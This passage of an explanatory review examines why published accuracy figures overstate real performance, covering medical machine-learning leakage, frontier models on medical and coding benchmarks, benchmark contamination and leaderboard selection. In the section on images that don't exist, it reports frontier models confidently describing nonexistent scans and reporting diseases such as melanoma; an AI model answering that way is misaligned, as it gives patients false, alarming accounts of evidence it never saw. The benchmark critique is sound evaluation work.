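True accuracy rises by eight points as the sample grows, while published accuracy falls by seven.

To estimate the ceiling for a real field, Saidi and colleagues searched for the values of *A*, *α*, *β*, *ζ* and *c* that best reproduce the average and spread of the field's published scores. They didn't know the threshold, so they estimated it from the lowest scores published at similar sample sizes. They tested the method on simulated teams that chose features using all their data and reported only high scores, and it closely recovered the true curve. They then applied it to seven fields. The last column gives later, larger studies for the fields where they found one.

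| Healthy people compared with people who have | Type of data | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Speech | 79% (75–83) | – |
| Other cognitive impairment | Speech | 76% (71–86) | – |
| Alzheimer's | Brain scans | 88% (84–96) | 91%, sample of 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | Brain scans | 73% (70–81) | 80%, sample of 1,100 |
| ADHD | Brain scans | 59% (50–68) | – |
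| Autism | Brain scans | 87% (80–93) | 75%, sample of 1,026 |
| Autism | Several types | 72% (65–77) | – |

The estimated ceiling on accuracy for detecting Alzheimer's from speech is lower than the 88% that the regression line predicts for a study of 30 people. If the estimate is right, many published accuracies are higher than any model of that kind could achieve, even with unlimited data.

Two of the three large studies scored within the estimated interval, though both were above the central estimate. The autism study scored 12 points below its estimate, outside the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the study's model could be improved. But the estimate may also be too high, because it rests on only 17 published studies, which is few for a method with five unknown values. One of the larger studies, with a sample of 640, reported 90% accuracy, and the method provides no way to check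 whether a high score from a large study is sound.

The method assumes that inflation shrinks as the sample grows. This is reasonable when the inflation comes from luck or repeated use of a test set, but not when it comes from a confounder. In the WearGait-PD walking data, the site would have predicted the diagnosis just as well if ten times as many people had been recruited at the same three sites. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when a model can use a stand-in for the diagnosis. The 79% ceiling for speech may therefore still be somewhat inflated by the background noise in the Pitt corpus.

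They also exclude the lowest-scoring tenth of studies as outliers, because journals do sometimes publish low scores and the model's strict threshold doesn't allow for that. Using the ceilings is better than accepting published averages as they are, but it can't replace a large study with sound data.

### How common the faults are

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have collected reviews that found leakage in research using machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reports 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update, in May 2024. Lyon (2024) mentions "thousands of erroneous papers" in a university news story, but the list does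 not document that many.

The list uses the word "leakage" broadly. It covers test data that influenced training, features that give away the answer, and test sets that don't represent the people or events a claim is about. The share of papers with faults varies enormously between reviews:

- In law, 156 of 171 papers had faults. This one review supplies almost a quarter of the total.
- In radiology, one review found faults in 39 of 50 papers and another in 16 of 62.
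- In neuropsychiatry, it was 53 of 100.
- In one review of brain imaging, it was 18 of 122.

These figures can't show how common leakage is in science overall, because the list includes only reviews that found a problem. The 648 are only the known cases, and the true number could be far higher. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that leakage doesn't prove a paper's conclusion is false. It did change the conclusion in their own test case, though, where four papers had reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

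In *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease*, Tabashum, Snyder and colleagues (2024) reviewed 113 studies published between January 2020 and April 2021. They were concerned that models fail outside the laboratory, but they counted how many studies held back some of their own data for a final test. Only 74 (65%) did. This standard is much easier to meet than external validation, which Pinto Neto and Pinho found to be rare.

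Forty-four of the 113 studies did not explain how, or whether, the researchers had tuned their model's settings, and another 31 tuned them by informal trial and error. Only five used nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings on one part of the data and tests them on another. At most 21 used subject-wise cross-validation, which never splits one person's data between training and testing. The number is probably lower, because the review groups this method with one that only balances the proportion of patients in each group. Some studies didn't need subject-wise cross-validation because they had just one measurement per person.

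### Incentives

A new method is easier to publish if it beats the old ones, so researchers have a reason to seek high scores. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* argues that authors will exaggerate as long as editors and reviewers reject sound work for not being vastly better than existing methods. *Machine learning for medical imaging* makes a similar point and cites a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets that found no statistically significant differences among the best methods. If the leading methods are about equal, many claims of a new record must be partly due to luck or extra tuning.

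There is some direct evidence of exaggeration. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* cites a review of cancer prediction models in which more than half of the papers used overly strong language, and about a quarter gave descriptions of their results that didn't match the numbers. Another sign would be published AUCs that bunch just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* argues that this should happen if researchers reanalyse their data until the AUC looks respectable. It adds that some researchers who do this may think they are following normal practice.

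Reusing the same public datasets makes the problem worse. Of the Parkinson's studies that Tabashum and colleagues reviewed, 39% used only public data. Hundreds of papers cite the same 195 vowel recordings or the Pitt corpus, and dozens used the autism photographs that later led to retractions. Sharing data makes results easier to check and compare, but it also lets each team learn from what worked for earlier teams on the same people. Saidi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the error from testing *t* versions of a model on *n* people grows in proportion to √(t/n). By that rule, testing a hundred versions could produce ten times the error of testing one on the same number of people. Nobody knows how much reuse has inflated scores on any particular voice dataset, because there is no record of all the attempts.

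Companies have a further reason to advertise high scores. *Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois et al., 2025) examined the websites of 25 start-ups that sell or develop voice-based health tests. Thirteen advertised accuracy, including one that claimed "up to 92%" for COVID-19 or Parkinson's. Blatter and colleagues note that it is unclear what "up to" means. If it refers to the best of several tests, the figure has the same problem as the winning team's score in the example above. Seventeen of the 25 companies gave no information about their training data, and only one described its data thoroughly.

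Blatter and colleagues collected the web pages mostly in early 2023 and left out blog posts and linked papers, so some companies may have described their data elsewhere. They suggest that start-ups stay quiet about their data because voice data lacks clear standards and openness brings little reward, but they did not interview the companies. Their study also can't show whether marketing affects what researchers publish. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, raises the possibility that companies leave failed evaluations unpublished, which is plausible but hard to measure. ResApp's failure became public during a takeover whose price depended on the result, but a private company with no buyer could have withheld a similar result.

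Kapoor and Narayanan consider hype the biggest cause of poor research. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they describe researchers who keep adjusting a model when it does badly but accept a good score without looking for leakage. This would bias results upward even if every researcher were sincere. The description is their impression of the field, though, and they don't measure how often this happens.

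### Whether the remedies work

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they see the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) adapts it to machine learning in two steps. Before training, researchers write down what they will predict, which data and baselines they will use, and how they will score the model. Before the final test, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

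Six PhD students tried this in the paper's trial. They had 90 minutes to predict teenagers' answers to questions about depression from habits such as watching television. Several had to be reminded to commit to a plan. The organisers thought that without the form, some would have tried two versions of the problem and kept whichever scored better. One student planned to fill in missing answers with the average and kept to that plan despite later preferring the most common answer. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. But the trial had no comparison group working without the form, and it did not measure whether the students' final scores were more accurate. It shows that the procedure is usable and might prevent some bias.

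A preregistered plan also has to be sound. A team could preregister a record-wise split and a comparison of 70-year-old patients with 40-year-old controls, follow the plan exactly and still get a meaningless score. The UK's COVID-19 study was convincing because its researchers planned the analysis in advance and compared people with the same symptoms. Researchers using old public datasets can also find it hard to say honestly that they know nothing about the test data.

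Reporting checklists can prompt researchers to look for such faults. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that earlier checklists did little about leakage, so they designed a form on which researchers must explain why their model has none. They say the form would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, which nobody could have found by reading the papers alone. However, they already knew about the errors, so this is a weak test of whether the form would help a reviewer who doesn't. The form also relies on honest answers, and checking them requires the data and code.

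They later led a group of 19 researchers who drew up a broader set of 32 recommendations, called REFORMS. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* illustrates the problem with a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had gathered over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. A good test of the checklist would be a trial that applied it to some papers and not others, followed by an independent search for errors in both groups. None of the papers cited here reports such a trial. Checklists also help only if researchers use them. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* found almost no preregistration or full reporting under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models, in research on diagnosing appendicitis.

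Another approach is to combine small studies into a large one. *Advancing vocal biomarkers and voice AI in healthcare* (Bélisle-Pipon, Toghranegar and Powell, 2026) describes a proposal for master protocols, under which many teams would record and analyse voices in the same way. This would make results easier to combine, but it would not be enough by itself. The WearGait-PD sites shared a protocol, yet participants' diagnoses could still be predicted from their site.

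The evidence is strongest for shared blind tests. When the organisers of the DREAM Challenge hid the answers, few entries clearly beat a baseline of age and sex. ResApp's test also did much worse on new patients. In Saidi and colleagues' equation, hiding the answers removes most of the overfitting, and reporting every entry removes the publication threshold. Luck still affects the scores, so the winner needs a second test on new people.

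Berisha and colleagues recommend that teams with only a few dozen patients give up on predicting a diagnosis. Such a team could instead build a model that measures one known sign of cognitive decline, such as talking around a forgotten word. Listeners can label that sign directly from a recording, and healthy people can supply much of the training data. The team would be claiming less, but it could gather enough data to test the claim properly.

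## Frontier models on medical tests and with real patients

Small samples are less of a problem for frontier models, because developers can test them on thousands of existing exam questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86% of 1,273 medical multiple-choice questions correctly, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). With that many questions, the margin of error is about one percentage point. But an exam question gives the model an organized summary of the patient and a short list of possible answers, which doctors don't get from real patients.

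### Microsoft's claim to beat doctors

In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, and was more cost-effective.

The test behind this claim was more realistic than an exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 difficult cases that the journal had published since 2017. A doctor or an AI system got a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers, and another marked the diagnosis. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a model such as OpenAI's o3 act as a panel of five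 doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who watches the costs.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 85% and the lower cost come from different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors, while the version that cost less than the doctors scored 79.9%. Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel.

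The 21 doctors worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They could take as long as they liked and order any test, but they could not search the internet or use a language model, because the published cases are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best doctor got 41% right. In ordinary practice they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The result is good evidence that o3 beats an unaided generalist on rare and puzzling cases, which is a narrower claim than Microsoft suggested in its announcement.

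Some other possible faults were minor. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases used to score the AI systems, but the systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of these recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the scores. Physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic marking on only five, usually because the automatic marking was too strict.

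A more serious limitation is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The system's specificity is therefore unknown, as with a biomarker model tested only on cases. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in everyone with a headache would lose no points on this test but would do a lot of harm in a clinic. Nori and colleagues state that they could not measure false positives and don't know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions.

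OpenAI's later comparisons don't have the restriction on looking things up. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored higher than physicians' written answers in all five categories that OpenAI compared. It also reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access on HealthBench Professional, another OpenAI benchmark. These comparisons are fairer to the doctors, but OpenAI designed the tests, and they measure the quality of written answers, not what patients do after reading them.

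### Removing the image

Many medical benchmarks include questions about an X-ray, a skin photograph or a microscope slide. The trivial baseline is to ask these questions without the image. Like the age-only and site-only baselines for Parkinson's disease, it is simple to run.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft did this with six models in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Two of the researchers had also worked on MAI-DxO. The questions came from NEJM and the medical journal *JAMA*, and each combined a short description of a patient with one or more images.

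| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Doctors also learn much from a patient's history, so a high score without the image is not a fault in itself. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. But GPT-5's 86.6% on the JAMA questions is not a measure of how well it reads medical images, because the images added less than four points.

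Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many simply asked for the diagnosis. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a careful doctor would.

To find out where the extra points came from, they changed the answer options. In one test they reordered the options, and in another they replaced all four wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. These are GPT-5's scores.

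| Answer options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without images and eight more correctly with them. Changes that small could be chance, although reordering lowered the accuracy of every model tested without images.

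Replacing the answer options had a much clearer effect. GPT-5 then scored no better than guessing without the image, so its extra points must have depended on the original options. Examiners choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a model can infer the answer from the list alone. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the questions in training and recognised them by their options.

Gu and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the models' medical skill is brittle, but the bottom row of the table also supports a more favourable conclusion. When the hints were removed, GPT-5 scored 90.9% with the image and 20.0% without it, so it was using the image. Ruling out unrelated diseases is easier than choosing between similar ones, but it still requires seeing the image.

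In a further test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% with the new images, though some of them may have been harder to read.

### Describing images that don't exist

A larger study, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), tested four newer models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

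That percentage includes correct guesses, so it sounds worse than it is. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, which is 63% of the accuracy of a model that scored 80% with the images. Comparing the score without images to the score for guessing is more informative. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, three of the models scored between 32% and 45% without images, well above the 20% expected from guessing. With images, they scored between 62% and 69%.

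Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and scored over ten percentage points higher than radiologists on average. The model could not read X-rays at all. It had learned the habits of the people and software that wrote the questions, much as a biomarker model can learn the sound of a clinic. The radiologists had no such training, so a frontier model that beats them on this benchmark might not be better at reading X-rays either.

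For a cleaner comparison, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of the questions in MicroVQA and 26% of those in MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of difficult clinical questions.

| Model | MicroVQA, all | MicroVQA, cleaned | MedXpertQA-MM, all | MedXpertQA-MM, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
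| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% | 65.9% | 39.1% |

The cleaned scores probably understate the models' visual skill. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the method discards many sound questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. But all three models stayed well above the 20% expected from guessing on the clinical questions, which suggests they do get useful information from clinical images.

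When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without comment. A no-image baseline that asks the model to guess can therefore underestimate how well the model can score without the images.

The models often describe a missing image if nobody tells them it is missing. On 200 questions about images that did not exist, every frontier model tested confidently described details more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro described these nonexistent scans and photographs, it reported disease more often than not, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis from a model that never saw it.

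The problem varies widely between subjects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that images improved accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains. A score on an image benchmark means little unless the developer also reports the score without the images.

### When members of the public ask the questions

A model can have the right knowledge and still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in Britain.

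Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

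Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| A relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model got the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
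| When the model talked with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one, which means a little under half of them did so. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average. All four groups of participants were right about 43% of the time, with no significant differences between them.

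The table shows two separate losses. The first occurred because the models often didn't get the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. Participants supplied more in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

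The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, only slightly more than for the models.

The gap between models and users may be somewhat exaggerated. Participants named an average of only 1.33 conditions each, and a model that lists more has more chances to include a relevant one. The participants were also acting, whereas someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to read the advice carefully. But these points can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, who were acting too.

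Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients got better results than people did, and their scores were only weakly related to those of real users. This is a reason to be cautious about newer comparisons with simulated patients. For example, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against eight physicians on 150 invented cases in Polish. It covers much more recent models but can't show how well they would work with the public.

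All three models in Bean and colleagues' study are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. A better model might ask for the missing details and give clearer advice. But some evidence suggests that newer products still make serious errors, even with complete information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of its responses to emergencies it recommended care that was less urgent than the patient needed. The test's 960 responses came from varying the details of the same 60 cases, so the 52% is based on fairly few different emergencies.

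### Studies with real patients

The most favourable result comes from Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and designed to take a medical history. It asks questions step by step, tracks what information is still missing, and summarises what it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

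Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which lists were AMIE's rated its lists about as highly as the doctors', but they rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

The 90% is best compared with the 66 to 73% of conversations in which Bean and colleagues' models mentioned a relevant condition. The comparison suggests a system that asks good questions can avoid much of the first loss. It provides little evidence about the second, because AMIE's patients then saw a doctor and did not have to act on its list alone.

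The study also had advantages that a public chatbot would lack. Patients had a single complaint, spoke English, used a computer rather than a phone, and had already been assessed as not needing emergency care. The study had no comparison group. The doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have influenced both their own lists and the final diagnosis, and so accounted for some of the agreement with AMIE.

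Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned people preparing for a medical appointment to one of two chatbots, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had minimal instructions, and the other guided people through a series of steps. The analysis covered 802 users of the Google Health app. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the other group. Clinicians also rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive.

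Both groups used the same model, so the improvement must have come from the design of the conversation. A developer could therefore help users without improving the model's exam score. But the study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot was better than a web search or a written list of questions. Only about half the conversations led to a survey response. Feeling prepared is also a weak measure of being prepared, and participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians'.

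The largest trial measured patient outcomes. It tested AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. OpenAI had reported that in an earlier study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Physicians had identified those errors by reviewing the visits, so fewer errors did not necessarily mean healthier patients.

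Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who in Kenya do much of the work of doctors, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

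The two groups of officers had seen very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the tool. They also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning, and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of the 1,000 cases. Like the participants in Britain, these trained clinicians often did not act on good advice.

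Some patients may still have benefited in ways the trial could not detect. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a baby with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. Such cases are rare in primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. Their own trial was much smaller. It enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results appeared in mid-2026, by which time OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with several newer models.

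## Frontier models on coding tests and public leaderboards

A computer can check code by running it, which is much quicker than holding a clinical trial, so developers often use coding benchmarks to show how good a new model is. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and scores on it became standard in announcements of frontier models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to do the same.

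### How SWE-bench Verified works

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works and what went wrong with it. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer later submitted a fix, along with tests to check it. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests.

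The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set contains tests that already passed, which are run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. A model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. Some descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

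A coding test that is too strict rejects good code and lowers a model's score. Scores rise when a test is so lenient that it accepts an incomplete fix, or when the model has already seen the tasks or their solutions in training, which is called contamination.

### What OpenAI's audit found

The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The counts in the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

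| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for something the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another, the programmer fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three.

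The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so if no model could pass them by skill alone, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and most tests that are too lenient would be among those.

### Contamination

Developers train their models on large amounts of public code, which can easily include the 12 projects, their release notes and the fixes. This is like a record-wise split, where a model is tested on voices it was trained on. A voice researcher can look at the training data and split it again, but outsiders can't see what a frontier model was trained on, so they have to look for signs of contamination in its answers.

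OpenAI first noticed such signs in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named "edit_only" that was missing from the task description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task in the benchmark, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks:

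- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment in the code word for word.
- GPT-5.2, given part of a description, wrote the original fix exactly. The fix included a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had. The examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world programming therefore goes further than the published evidence.

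Contamination raises scores more when tests are strict, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the names and extra features that the tests require. Suppose two models are equally good at programming and can each solve all 418 tasks in which the audit found no fault, but one has also memorized the fixes for 50 of the faulty tasks. That model scores 93.6%, and the other scores 83.6%.

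Scores have since passed 83.6%. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, Claude Fable 5 led one public ranking in June 2026 with 95.0%. A model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered some fixes, but a very capable model could also guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code. The score alone can't show how much each contributed.

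### The replacement that also failed

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In its contamination check, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

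An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, put the number at 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

The engineers in this audit also found tests that were too lenient, and named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, or about 69. About 180 other tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, had faults that would mostly cause correct work to fail. If those were all impossible to pass, no model could score much above 75%, yet the best scored 80.3%. Some of the "broken" tasks must therefore have been passable, and some models must have met unstated requirements.

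OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models. No single test has replaced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, features Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work through a computer's command line, alongside tests of science and office work. OpenAI published charts for nine benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists all nine, one of which is internal to OpenAI. Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones.

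### Leaderboards that use votes

Chatbot Arena avoids fixed questions and answers altogether. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before seeing the models' names. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

On leaderboards where visitors vote between two models' replies, models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Models cannot memorise the answers, because visitors keep making up new requests. But people vote for the reply they prefer, which may be a friendly, confident one that they haven't checked for correctness.

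Developers can also choose which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined a sample of the site's votes and found that developers could test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues consider their counts conservative because they exclude the site's separate leaderboards for images and code.

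If a developer publishes only the highest-rated of many versions, that version's rating will be too high for the same reason that the winner among twenty equally good research teams looks better than it is. New votes after the release can correct the part that was luck, but not the part that came from choosing the version whose style voters like most, since later voters will like it too.

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when the site tested it. LMArena, which runs the site, changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised.

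LMArena rejected the broader criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, arguing that every developer was free to submit several versions, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This is a better reply to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical problem, because selecting the best of several versions inflates a rating even if everyone is allowed to do it. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

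Some of the paper's evidence is also indirect. Singh and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top of the leaderboard on 4 March 2025, and they use simulations to show that private testing could plausibly cause such rapid changes. The same changes could also happen if two companies released better models at about the same time.

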